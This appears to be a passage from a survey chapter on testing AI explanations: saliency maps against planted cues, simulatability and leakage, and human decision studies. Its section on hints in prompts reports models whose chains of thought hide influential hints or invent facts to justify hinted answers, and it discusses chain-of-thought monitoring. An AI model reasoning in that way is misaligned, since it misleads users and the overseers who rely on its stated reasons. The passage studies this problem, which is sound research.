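In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted a misleading cue by placing every bird in their training pictures against a sky and every dog against a bamboo forest. They then trained a small network to tell birds from dogs. When they tested it on backgrounds without animals, it gave 97% of them the label of the animal they had been paired with, so it had clearly learned the backgrounds.

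They then compared maps from 15 methods, not including Grad-CAM, with a reference map that put all the importance on the background. Their similarity measure is 1 for identical pictures and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, while SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad scored below 0.08. With a second reference, based on each method's own map of the background without the animal, every method scored at least 0.78, and SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad scored highest. The second reference is lenient because it partly compares a method with itself. Most of the maps did point to the background, but the higher scores make the evidence look more uniform than it is.

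People made limited use of such maps. In the same study, 54 participants acted as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw pictures of dogs, the predicted breeds and the maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale. With plain gradients or SmoothGrad, the median rating was 4 for a normal model and 2 for one that relied on the background. With integrated gradients, it was 3 for both. Most participants noticed that the background-reliant model's maps did not highlight what they had expected, but some recommended the model anyway. Participants rejected models with other faults more firmly, mainly because the predicted breeds were wrong.

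Those participants saw pictures that contained the cue. A person who inspects a real model may not have such pictures, or may not know what to look for in them. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using X-rays of hands and knees and pictures of dogs. They planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in one class, such as the hands of children before puberty. To check whether a model relied on the cue, they added the cue to pictures that the model had placed in other classes. The model counted as relying on the cue if it now placed more than 85% of these pictures in the class where the cue had been planted. For a normal model, the figure had to be below 10%.

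The table shows how closely the maps resembled an ideal map that highlights only the tag. All the pictures contained the tag, but only one of the two models used it.

| Method | Hands, model relies on tag | Hands, model ignores tag | Dogs, model relies on tag | Dogs, model ignores tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
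| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

For the dogs, the maps highlighted the tag about equally whether or not the model relied on it. Guided backpropagation has the highest score in every column, which fits its failure in the sanity checks, because a method that partly redraws the picture will redraw the tag too. All four methods performed poorly on the blurred background, even though the researchers knew exactly where it was.

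On pictures without the tag, the two models' maps had a similarity of 0.32 to 0.42 for every method except guided backpropagation. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps gave no sign of the unknown cue. By their own scale, however, scores this low mean that the maps looked rather different. A better argument for their conclusion is that a user normally has only one model and so can't compare its maps with another's.

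Their experiment with 200 people is more direct evidence. Only some participants received a warning about possible cues. Without any explanation, both groups gave the model that relied on the cue a median rating of 4 out of 5. With SmoothGrad maps, the median was 3 in both groups, so the maps made people more doubtful but did not lead them to reject the model. The median fell to 2 only when participants had both the warning and results from TCAV, which measures how much the model's prediction of a class depends on a given concept. The user has to name the concept first, so TCAV cannot find a cue that nobody suspects.

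*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, a 2022 paper, is more optimistic. It proposes another way to compare explanation methods and argues that some may detect unknown cues. Neither study by Adebayo and colleagues tested Grad-CAM on a planted cue, so they do not refute the doctor and nurse example. But their results make it risky to generalise from that example, because the researchers could recognise the bias once they saw it.

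### Hints in the prompt

Turpin and colleagues extended this kind of test to written reasoning in 2023. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they gave models worked examples whose answers followed a positional pattern, or attributed an answer to an authority figure. These cues influenced the models' answers on a range of reasoning tasks, but the chains of thought did not mention them.

Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, repeated the test on early reasoning models. In one example, the question is which culture, previously known as the temple-mound builders, lived mainly on maize and squash. Without a cue, the model correctly chooses "Mississippian". When the prompt adds that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is "Hohokam", the model switches to "Hohokam". A second model then judges whether the reasoning attributes the switch to the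 professor's opinion, rather than merely repeating that opinion.

DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the professor's influence in 59% of the switched cases, compared with 7% for the non-reasoning model built on the same base. The other two reasoning models scored 47% and 68%. The three reasoning models acknowledged a less obvious cue less often, between 17% and 35% of the time. This cue was a black square beside the correct answer in each worked example and beside one option in the real question. When a user objected, "I don't think that is right. Are you sure?", almost no response attributed the change of answer to the objection.

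Chua and Evans suspect that some training methods discourage models from acknowledging the cue. Developers often train non-reasoning models with a reward model, which scores whole responses according to human preferences. When Chua and Evans used GPT-4o as a stand-in for a reward model, it preferred responses that didn't mention the cue. This evidence is indirect because they didn't have access to the reward models used to train the tested systems.

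Chen and colleagues (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 with six kinds of hint. According to Young, Claude's reasoning acknowledged influential hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time, and chains of thought that omitted the hints tended to be longer. When a model was trained by reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward, its reasoning mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

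Young applied the same six kinds of hint, in more explicit wording, to 12 open-weight reasoning models, the newest from early 2026. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions with and without hints towards a wrong option. A hint counted as influential if the answer changed to that option. The five kinds of hint that added text to the prompt were influential in 10,276 of 29,880 runs.

Young scored the reasoning in two ways. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. In the other, a program searched for keywords and sent unclear cases to three other models. The table leaves out the sixth hint, which moved the wrong option to first place and rarely changed an answer.

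| What the prompt contained | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the keyword-based method |
|---|---|---|
| A claim that the model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The answer expected by an automated grader | 77.7% | 80.6% |
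| An answer obtained through unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) attributes the gaps to different definitions. The keyword search checks whether the reasoning mentions the hint, while Sonnet is prompted to judge whether the hint serves as a reason for the answer. In one example, the reasoning mentions the professor's suggestion and then states that careful analysis of the chemical properties also leads to B. This response passes the keyword search, but Sonnet rejects it. Sonnet's verdict seems better because the claim of independent agreement is misleading if the hint changed the answer.

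The choice of method also changes how the models rank. Qwen3.5-27B comes first with the keyword-based method, at 98.9%, but seventh with Sonnet, at 68.3%. Sonnet's scores range from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1 scores 74.8%, almost twice the rate that Chen and colleagues reported. Young suggests that the more explicit hints, a possible update to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement explain the difference.

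Users who see only the final answer learn much less about the hint. Keywords related to the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets this as suppression, but a short final answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway.

### How much did the hint matter?

Comparing one run with a cue to one without is a crude way to test whether the cue influenced the answer, because models sometimes change their answers by chance. Chua and Evans found such chance changes in about 1% to 5% of cases, while their cues usually changed the answer in 10% to 30%.

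Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, measured influence more precisely. They tested SmolLM3 and small versions of Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4, using 800 pairs of questions and suggested answers per model. They ran each pair 500 times with the hint and 500 times without it (200 each for SmolLM3), then compared the log-odds of the suggested answer, $\log \frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is its probability. On average, a hint raised the log-odds by about the same amount for any starting $p$ between 0.1 and 0.9.

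If a hint raises the log-odds of an option by 1, a model that chose that option 10% of the time would now choose it about 23% of the time. Over many runs, the model would choose the option almost half as often without the hint as with it. Some of the answers counted as influenced by the hint in a single-run test are therefore probably coincidences, and in those cases reasoning that doesn't mention the hint may have left nothing out.

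Guo and colleagues attributed the hints to a professor, a friend or the user's dog. Hints from the friend and the dog had nearly the same effect. One response from Qwen included the sentence "I must trust the Dog's intuition." This may well be a faithful explanation of the model's answer, even though it is a poor reason for giving that answer.

### Labels that sway a judge

Developers also use language models as judges, which compare texts and explain which is better. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) tested whether irrelevant labels affect the verdicts and explanations of five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In most of their experiments, a language model wrote two equivalent summaries of a document. The researchers labelled one as written by a language model and the other as written by an older summarisation program. They then swapped the labels, removed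 them or replaced them with an uninformative badge, without changing the summaries.

In one condition, the judges saw the swapped labels first and then the original ones, and they changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts. This suggests that the labels mattered, but the experiment had no comparison in which the judges simply answered again, so repeating the question may have caused some of the changes. In the first verdicts, all the net movement with the original labels went towards the summary whose label the researchers expected to win, but almost none did with the swapped labels. This is puzzling, because judges that simply followed the labels should have moved in both directions.

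Tapwal and colleagues also looked at explanations for verdicts that stayed the same when they introduced labels. The wording matched the favoured label in about 43% of cases for Mistral-7B and 25% to 35% for Llama-3.1-8B, but in at most 10% for the other three models. They report that the explanations changed overall by 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is hard to believe because, by their formula, it would mean that the two explanations had almost opposite meanings, as measured by the model used to compare them, even though both justified the same verdict.

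A separate experiment gives clearer evidence. The researchers padded one summary with redundant text, which shifted the judges' verdicts towards it by 4 to 11 percentage points. Asking the judges to reason in writing about accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency first increased the shift to 9 to 14 points, and more of their explanations echoed the cue.

Making the judges record their evidence, with quotations, before they scored the summaries did help. They could not change this evidence later, and the shift fell to at most 2 points. These results cover only summaries and have no confidence intervals, but they suggest that a judge's explanation is more reliable if the judge has to record its evidence before giving a verdict.

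### Scoring a region and scoring a sentence

A saliency map passes this kind of test if it highlights the region that contains the cue, even though it doesn't show which property of that region the model used. If a map highlights the sky behind a bird, the network may have used the blue colour, the smooth texture or the lack of bamboo. Similarly, the doctor and nurse maps could not show whether the model used hair length or hair colour. To find out, researchers have to change one property at a time and run the model again. The blurred background is even harder to identify from a map, because the cue is a property of a large area rather than an object with a clear outline.

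A free-text rationale can name the planted cue exactly, as in "the professor chose D", or omit it and give another reason. A saliency map assigns a value to every part of the picture, so it cannot omit a planted tag in quite the same way, but it can give the tag a low value.

Tests also need to check for false alarms, in which an explanation cites a cue that didn't influence the model. Adebayo and colleagues included models that ignored the tag, and found that a highlighted tag was weak evidence that a model relied on it. Most hint tests score only the cases in which the answer changed, so a model could get a perfect score by saying that every hint influenced it. Chua and Evans therefore also calculated a score that penalises false acknowledgements, and the reasoning models still did better. Tapwal and colleagues looked for something similar in cases where the verdict stayed the same, although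 a label can influence a judge without changing its verdict.

### Is an omitted hint a false explanation?

Zaman and Srivastava distinguished incomplete from unfaithful explanations in response to hint tests like these. They reproduced the usual result with three small models, whose chains of thought left out at least 80% of influential hints. They then applied other tests to the same texts and found that a text could omit the hint and still be relevant to the answer. For Llama 3.2 3B, at least half of the chains of thought they could evaluate contained a step whose removal from the model's knowledge changed the answer.

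They also sampled 128 responses per question and estimated the chance that at least one of $k$ responses would mention the hint. For Gemma 3 4B and the professor's opinion, the chance rose to almost 90% with 16 responses. Zaman and Srivastava take the rise as a sign that single responses were merely incomplete. But the chance of at least one mention rises with $k$ whatever the cause. If each response independently mentioned the hint 13% of the time, the chance with 16 responses would be

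$$1 - 0.87^{16} \approx 0.89.$$

A user normally reads one response, not the best of 16. For hints in metadata or marked with black squares, extra responses made little difference in the small models. The model that detected mentions found only 31% of those that human annotators had marked.

Their causal analysis is stronger. They took reasoning that a model had written under the influence of a hint but that didn't mention it, and attached this reasoning to the original question without the hint. If $x$ is the original question, $c$ the original reasoning, $c_h$ the reasoning written with the hint and $p_h$ the probability of the hinted answer, the indirect effect is the average of

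$$p_h(x, c_h) - p_h(x, c).$$

When the hint was the professor's opinion, this effect was clearly different from zero for all three small models on all three tasks. The reasoning had become an argument for the hinted answer. The hint often also had a direct effect that did not pass through the text. *Thought Branches* (2025) describes restarting the reasoning at different points to see whether a hint acts early, late or gradually.

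These results show that reasoning can contribute to an answer without naming the hint, but the omission can still mislead. In Chua and Evans's example, a response that doesn't mention the professor falsely associates the Hohokam with the temple-mound builders. This explanation is worse than incomplete because it replaces the real influence with an invented fact.

A model's failure to mention a hint is harder to judge when the hint is correct, because the model can justify its answer using only true reasons. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Tests that plant only wrong answers may therefore overestimate how often models acknowledge hints in general.

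How much an omission matters also depends on what the reader wants to do. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), experiments by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, suggest that chains of thought might contain enough information for developers to monitor a model, even if they leave out some influences. Someone deciding whether to accept a single answer needs to know about the missing hint, because it may be the only reason the model gave that answer.

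## Whether an explanation lets someone predict the model

A planted cue lets researchers check for one known influence on a model. A broader test is whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will output. The observer can be a person or another model. Simulatability is the improvement in the observer's predictions:

$$\text{simulatability} = \text{accuracy with the explanation} - \text{accuracy without it}.$$

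If people correctly predict 60% of a classifier's labels from the pictures alone and 75% when they also have heat maps, the maps have a simulatability of 15 percentage points. The first figure is subtracted because people can often predict a model without help. A good classifier usually labels pictures correctly, so they can guess its label by recognizing what is in the picture.

The measure can score a heat map and a sentence on the same scale because it scores only the observer's prediction. Researchers don't have to delete the pixels that a sentence refers to, or compare a map with a human-written reason. The comparison is fair as long as the explanations concern the same model and inputs, and the observers are equally capable.

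In forward simulation, the observer predicts the model's output for the input that the explanation is about. In counterfactual simulation, the observer gets an explanation of one output and predicts the output for a different input. Counterfactual simulation is harder because the observer has to work out from the explanation how the model behaves more generally.

### Explanations that give away the answer

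An explanation can help people succeed at forward simulation by giving away the model's answer without showing why the model chose it. Researchers call this leakage. The T5 rationale for the hamburger question, "having fun is the only thing that people are trying to do", leaks in this way. Heat maps can leak too. If a method coloured the left half of the picture for "cat" and the right half for "dog", people would soon be able to predict every label.

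Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, proposed a correction for written rationales. Their observer, which they call the simulator, is a T5 model trained to predict another model's answers. A rationale counts as leaking if the simulator can predict the answer from the rationale alone. Let $a_i$ be 1 if the simulator is right about example $i$ when it has both the input and the rationale, and 0 otherwise. Let $b_i$ be the same for the input alone. If $n_1$ rationales leak and $n_0$ do not, then

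$$\text{LAS}_1 = \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i\ \text{leaking}} (a_i - b_i), \qquad \text{LAS}_0 = \frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{i\ \text{not leaking}} (a_i - b_i),$$

$$\text{LAS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{LAS}_0 + \text{LAS}_1\right).$$

Suppose that 80 of 100 rationales leak. For these 80, the simulator gets 56 right without the rationale and 76 with it, a gain of 25 percentage points. For the other 20, it gets 12 right without the rationale and 10 with it, a loss of 10 points. Ordinary simulatability is 18 points, because the total rises from 68 to 86. The leakage-adjusted score is the average of the two groups' changes, $(25 - 10)/2 = 7.5$ points.

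Hase and colleagues do not consider leakage a fault in itself. "People who are drunk have difficulty speaking" points to the answer "slurred speech" because it is a good reason. They estimate that human-written rationales leak about 85% of the time in CoS-E and 97% in e-SNLI, so on e-SNLI the few that don't leak determine half the score. The "leaking" label is also noisy, because a simulator that guesses blindly among three options will be right about a third of the time, and the test will count those rationales as leaking.

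The table compares human-written rationales with those of four T5 systems. For the human-written ones, the simulator had to predict the dataset's answer.

| Source of the rationale | Simulator's accuracy, CoS-E | LAS, CoS-E | LAS, e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 90.1% | 14.7 | 4.3 |
| Separate writer, one rationale for each option before the system chooses | 88.5% | 10.3 | 6.7 |
| Separate writer, one rationale before the answer | 82.2% | 3.8 | 0.6 |
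| Same model as the answer, rationale depends on the answer | 92.3% | −1.3 | 4.3 |
| Same model as the answer, rationale does not depend on the answer | 81.1% | −7.1 | −15.8 |

On CoS-E, the post-hoc rationales in the fourth row score higher than the human-written ones on accuracy, but their adjusted score is indistinguishable from zero. BLEU did not correlate with the adjusted score.

Hase and colleagues also asked crowd workers to rate the rationales. Leakage was the best predictor of a high rating, while the adjusted score had no clear relation to the ratings. People apparently liked rationales that gave away the answer, which is another reason not to treat human ratings as evidence about the model.

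Three of the researchers then acted as simulators on 600 examples. The human and T5 results agreed fairly well on leakage (a rank correlation of 0.53) but much less on the scores for individual rationales (0.29). The measure is therefore safer for comparing systems than for judging a single rationale.

### What people can predict from heat maps

Selvaraju and colleagues ran two studies with crowd workers when they introduced Grad-CAM. In one, 43 workers saw maps for photographs that contained exactly two kinds of object and had to say which object each map was for. The study used 90 combinations of picture and object and collected nine answers for each map. The workers were right 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44% with guided backpropagation. Guessing would give 50%, so workers using Guided Grad-CAM did only modestly better than chance.

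This study measured whether a map is specific to a class, which differs from simulatability. For the picture of the cat with added noise, a worker could correctly say that the map was for "tiger cat" without knowing that the model's label was "airliner".

In the other study, 54 workers compared two networks, VGG-16 and the less accurate AlexNet, on pictures that both had labelled correctly. They rated which network seemed more reliable, from −2 (clearly AlexNet) to 2 (clearly VGG-16), but were not asked to predict what either network would do. The average rating was 1.00 with guided backpropagation and 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM. Selvaraju and colleagues conclude that their maps help people trust the better model. But guided backpropagation alone produced most of this preference for VGG-16, even though its maps barely depend on what the upper layers have learned. The workers may have been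 responding to how clean the maps looked.

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested prediction directly with 1,150 participants. In each of three rounds, people studied five pictures with the classifier's labels, either with or without heat maps. They then predicted the classifier's labels for seven new pictures. The new pictures came without heat maps, so a map could not reveal the label and could help only if people had learned something from it about how the classifier worked.

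The three tasks were quite different:

- One classifier had learned to tell huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass.
- Another sorted leaves into two plant families that people could not easily distinguish by shape.
- The third was a standard ImageNet classifier that often confused kit foxes with red foxes.

Half of the classifier's labels for the huskies and foxes in the study were wrong, so participants could not predict them just by recognising the animal. To test whether any map would help simply by making people pay more attention, the study showed one group maps that marked whatever stood out in the picture and were unrelated to the classifier.

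Colin and colleagues report ratios of accuracy. The table gives the same results as differences in percentage points, averaged over the three rounds.

| Map | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Grad-CAM | +20.9 | +7.4 | −6.3 |
| Occlusion | +13.3 | +7.4 | −4.5 |
| SmoothGrad | +12.4 | +9.8 | −4.4 |
| Integrated gradients | +9.5 | +8.3 | −1.3 |
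| Plain gradients | +4.0 | +9.6 | +0.1 |
| Unrelated to the classifier | −3.0 | +1.6 | −3.8 |

Grad-CAM was the best method by far for the huskies and wolves, where a rough highlight over the snow gives people all the information they need. On the leaves, only SmoothGrad, plain gradients and integrated gradients were significantly better than no map. Colin and colleagues call SmoothGrad the most useful method overall because it helped significantly on both tasks. That seems generous, since Grad-CAM scored less than a point below integrated gradients on the leaves, and only the latter's improvement was significant. None of the methods helped with the foxes.

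They tried to find out why, but scores on the deletion test did not explain it. If anything, the maps that scored better were slightly less useful to people. How similar the two classes' highlighted regions looked was a better predictor, though with only three tasks, other differences between them could produce the same pattern. A map can show that the classifier used a fox's ear, but people also need to know whether it used the ear's width, its point or its colour. A sentence could in principle name the ear's shape, but Colin and colleagues did not test sentences.

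### Guarantees that do not help with prediction

Some saliency methods come with mathematical guarantees, but these do not ensure that a user can predict the model. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, proved that scores from methods that are both complete and linear, such as integrated gradients and SHAP, can fail to improve on random guessing for inferring how a model behaves. A method is complete if its scores add up to the full change in output from the baseline. It is linear if, roughly, its scores for a sum of two functions are the sums of their separate scores. The proof also assumes that the model comes from a moderately rich class of functions, a condition that neural networks easily meet.

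Two functions of a single input show how this can happen. Both output 0 at the baseline input of 0 and 1 at an input of 1, but the first rises steadily while the second climbs to 1.5 at an input of 0.75 and then falls back to 1. Completeness requires the input's score to be 1 in both cases, because both outputs rise by 1 overall. If the input then increases slightly and the slopes continue, the first output rises and the second falls, so a user who knows only the score cannot predict the direction of the change.

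The theorem shows only that such methods can fail, so it is compatible with the leaf experiment, in which integrated gradients raised people's accuracy by about eight points. Plain gradients, which are not complete, correctly answer the question about a small enough increase. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding first what the user wants to know. If the question is what happens when an input changes, it may be best to change the input repeatedly and run the model each time.

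An explanation of one version of a model may also fail to carry over to the next. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are strongly correlated. A complete ranking places one feature of every pair above the other. If two features carry almost the same information, equally good models may rely on different ones, so a complete ranking that stays the same across those models must be wrong about some of them.

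### Guessing whether an answer was right

Park and colleagues used their Pointing and Justification model to test sentences and maps together. People saw a picture, a question, the correct answer and an explanation, but not the model's answer. They guessed whether the model had answered correctly, which it had in exactly half of the cases.

| Explanation | VQA-X | ACT-X |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.5% |
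| Sentence only | 61.5% | 76.5% |
| Sentence and map | 70.0% | 80.5% |
| Sentence and map, trained on picture descriptions | 66.5% | 72.5% |

Park and colleagues conclude that explanations help and that combining the two forms helps most. On questions about pictures, adding the map raised accuracy by 8.5 points, twice the gain from the sentence alone. The study had no group with only a map, so it did not measure the effect of a map by itself. The version with a map also generated better sentences, which may account for some of its advantage.

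Leakage is a more serious problem here. In one of their examples, the question is whether a man looks happy, and the correct answer is "no". The model answered "yes" and explained, "because he has a smile on his face". A reader can tell from this explanation that the model said "yes" and was wrong. The explanation helps the reader catch the mistake because it gives away the model's answer, but it doesn't show how the model arrived at that answer. Hase and colleagues' adjustment would have been informative here, but it came two years later.

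*Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (2018), another study of question answering about pictures, found that the explanations available at the time did not help people predict a model's answers and failures. People could still predict these better than chance, and they improved after practice with the model. For at least some systems, people may learn more from watching a model at work than from explanations.

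### Turning a saliency map into sentences

A heat map and a sentence usually differ in content as well as form, so comparing them mixes the effects of both. In *Saliency Map Verbalization*, Feldhus, Hennig and colleagues (2022) tried to separate these effects by putting the same saliency map into words. They applied integrated gradients to BERT models that classified film reviews as positive or negative and news items into four topics. A program inserted the most important words into fixed sentence templates, and GPT-3.5 wrote freer text from the same words and scores. For the film reviews, the study also included highlights from a separate method.

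Ten people with a background in computational linguistics predicted BERT's labels. They saw each text with one kind of explanation and rated the explanation's helpfulness from 1 to 7.

| Explanation | Predicted correctly, reviews | Predicted correctly, news | Helpfulness, reviews | Helpfulness, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map | 90.8% | 79.8% | 4.73 | 5.26 |
| Highlight | 85.9% | – | 4.19 | – |
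| Template sentences | 87.5% | 79.5% | 4.46 | 4.65 |
| GPT-3.5 text | 94.1% | 77.6% | 5.80 | 5.63 |

People rated GPT-3.5's text the most helpful on both tasks, but their predictions on the news task were least accurate when they read it. Readers can usually guess the label of an angry film review without an explanation. Because the study had no group without explanations, we can compare the formats but can't tell whether any of them improved predictions.

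GPT-3.5 also made mistakes when it put the heat maps into words, at least for the film reviews. It interpreted negative scores correctly in all of the news items but only 72.5% of the reviews, where it often confused a negative score with negative sentiment. In one review it changed "good premise" to "bad premise". Feldhus and colleagues removed the predicted label and close synonyms from its text to limit leakage, but removing every hint is hard. In one text, GPT-3.5 wrote that certain words "are associated with positive emotions and experiences", which nearly gives away the label "positive". Leakage could be why GPT-3.5's text did well on the reviews. On reviews that BERT had misclassified, people predicted BERT's label 85% of the time with the text and 74% with the heat map.

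Template sentences avoid invented content, and they performed slightly worse than the heat map on both tasks. Putting a map into words therefore made the model easier to predict only when the writer added something the map did not contain.

### Six explanations of the same answer

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, made the most direct comparison between saliency scores and free-text rationales. They used only text, so the saliency scores are for words and sentences instead of pixels. They made 1,204 pairs of questions, each pair about a single passage, from SQuAD 2.0, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages, including some whose answers are not in the passage. Three small models, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, answered the questions.

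The test has four steps:

1. A model answers the original question, and the researchers obtain an explanation of this answer.
2. The same model answers the follow-up question.
3. A predictor, GPT-5-mini, receives the original question and answer and predicts the model's answer to the follow-up.
4. The predictor tries again with the explanation. Simulatability is the increase in the percentage of predictions that exactly match the model's answer.

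Hong and Roth draw the follow-up question, which they call "counterfactual", at random from the other questions about the passage, so it can be almost unrelated to the original.

They obtained saliency scores with MExGen, a method that alters parts of the passage and measures the effect on the answer. One original question asks who patented a high-pressure compound engine in 1805, and the model answers "Arthur Woolf". The six explanations for this answer were as follows:

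- **Top sentence:** a template states that the model mainly relied on the sentence about Woolf's patent, and quotes it.
- **Top token:** a template names "Arthur" as the most important token.
- **Sentence and token:** a template gives both.
- **Rewritten:** GPT-4o-mini turns the same evidence into one fluent sentence.
- **Post-hoc rationale:** the model answers, then explains that the text links Woolf directly to the patent.
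- **Chain of thought:** the model reasons before it answers, and notes that the patent dates from 1805, not 1804.

The table shows the gains in percentage points.

| Explanation | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Top sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Sentence and token | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Post-hoc rationale | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Rewritten | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
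| Top token | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

The best explanation in this ranking is free text and the next best is a saliency score in a template, but both families also include explanations that barely help, so the divide between saliency and free text does not explain the ranking. Length does not explain it either, because Llama's chains of thought averaged 31 words and its post-hoc rationales 26. The difference in how much these two kinds of rationale help is large, considering that the same model wrote both.

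The explanation with both the sentence and the token contains everything in the top-sentence explanation, yet for Llama it is only about half as useful. Either the extra token misled the predictor, GPT-5-mini, or GPT-5-mini is sensitive to changes in wording that have little to do with information. Hong and Roth repeated the Llama test with DeepSeek-R1 as the predictor. Chain of thought still came first by a wide margin, with a gain of 17.9 points, but the gain from the top sentence fell from 16.9 to 3.9. The two predictors gave the same answer only 29% of the time when they had the top sentence, compared with 53% for chain of thought. The advantage of chain of thought looks solid, but the size of the benefit from a saliency score depends heavily on the predictor.

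### Information about the model or about the passage

An explanation can improve predictions by giving the observer information about the task instead of the model. Hong and Roth tested this by giving the predictor one model's chain of thought and asking it to predict another model's answers. The table shows the gains in percentage points.

| Whose reasoning | Predicting Llama | Predicting Mistral | Predicting Qwen |
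|---|---|---|---|
| Llama's | 24.0 | 16.3 | 20.1 |
| Mistral's | 19.0 | 18.4 | 21.8 |
| Qwen's | 22.8 | 17.4 | 22.3 |

A model's own reasoning was always the most useful for predicting it, but by a small margin. The average gain was 21.5 points with the model's own reasoning and 19.6 with another model's, so about nine tenths of the benefit did not depend on which model had written the text. On a looser score that gives credit for partly matching answers, Mistral's reasoning was slightly better than Qwen's own for predicting Qwen. Hong and Roth acknowledge that information about the task makes up most of the gain.

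In one of their examples, the follow-up question asks when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. Without an explanation, the predictor answers 1890. Given the chain of thought, which states that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine, founded in 1263, the predictor correctly expects the model to say that the question has no answer. But the predictor has learned a fact about the passage, and any competent model would give the same reply.

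The predictor may not have had the passage, since it would hardly have made up the date 1890 with the text in front of it. Hong and Roth's formulas include the passage in the predictor's input, but the prompt in their appendix contains only the two questions, the model's answer and the explanation. Without the passage, any explanation that quoted or summarised it would help the predictor, whatever the model had relied on. A test on Llama partly fits this suspicion, because even a random sentence from the passage raised accuracy by 4.5 points. The sentence with the highest saliency score raised it by 16.9 points, so the scores did select something more useful than a random sentence. That doesn't show the sentence helped because the model had relied on it, since a sentence that answers one question may also be more likely to bear on the next.

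Hong and Roth also checked their results with a method that needs no predictor. For each of the three models, they trained two copies of a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, to imitate it. One copy learned only from the model's answers, while the other also learned from its explanations. Both then answered the follow-up questions, this time with the passage. If explanations contain useful information about a model, the copy that learned from them should imitate it better.

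Learning from chains of thought improved imitation of Llama by 15.3 points but of Mistral by only 3.3. Post-hoc rationales did slightly better for Mistral, with an improvement of 4.3 points. Saliency-based explanations made almost no difference. The effect of the top sentence ranged from −1.0 to 0.2 points across the three models. Hong and Roth attribute the disagreement to the difference between using an explanation on the spot and learning from many. The missing passage may also explain it, since a quoted sentence adds little for a model that can already read the whole text.

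They report that the two methods agree best for chain of thought. But they calculated each correlation from only six values (two scores for each of three models), and the two scores largely measure the same thing.

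## How each form changes the decisions people make with AI advice

A doctor who gets advice from an AI system rarely needs to predict its next output, but does have to decide whether to accept this one. A good explanation would help the doctor accept correct advice and reject wrong advice. Over-reliance means agreeing with the advice when it is wrong, and an average can hide it. Suppose that the advice is right a share $a$ of the time, and that an explanation raises people's accuracy by $g$ points when the advice is right and lowers it by $l$ points when it is wrong. Overall accuracy then changes by

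$$a g - (1 - a)\, l.$$

If the advice is right 70% of the time, an explanation that raises people's accuracy by 3 points when the advice is right and lowers it by 7 points when the advice is wrong leaves their overall accuracy unchanged. Researchers therefore have to score decisions on correct and wrong advice separately.

### Chest X-rays with text, maps or both

In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) compared the two forms in a study of 85 doctors and medical students. They looked for people who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists, because they would know enough to disagree with an AI system but still have a reason to consult it.

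Each participant judged 80 X-rays, 20 in each of four conditions: the AI's advice alone, the advice with a Grad-CAM map, the advice with a free-text rationale, and the advice with both. The advice named one finding, such as pneumonia, and participants rated it as not present, maybe present or definitely present. The researchers chose cases so that the advice was right 70% of the time. They varied the order of the conditions, told participants that each condition used a different AI model, and promised double pay to the top 20%.

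A single network produced all the advice. Its image-processing part, a DenseNet, reduces each X-ray to feature maps of 7 × 7 cells, which the researchers used to make the Grad-CAM maps. A text decoder wrote the rationale from the same features and the predicted finding, so the rationales were post-hoc. The decoder had learned from sentences in real radiology reports, which link a finding to its evidence and often mention location, size, severity and certainty.

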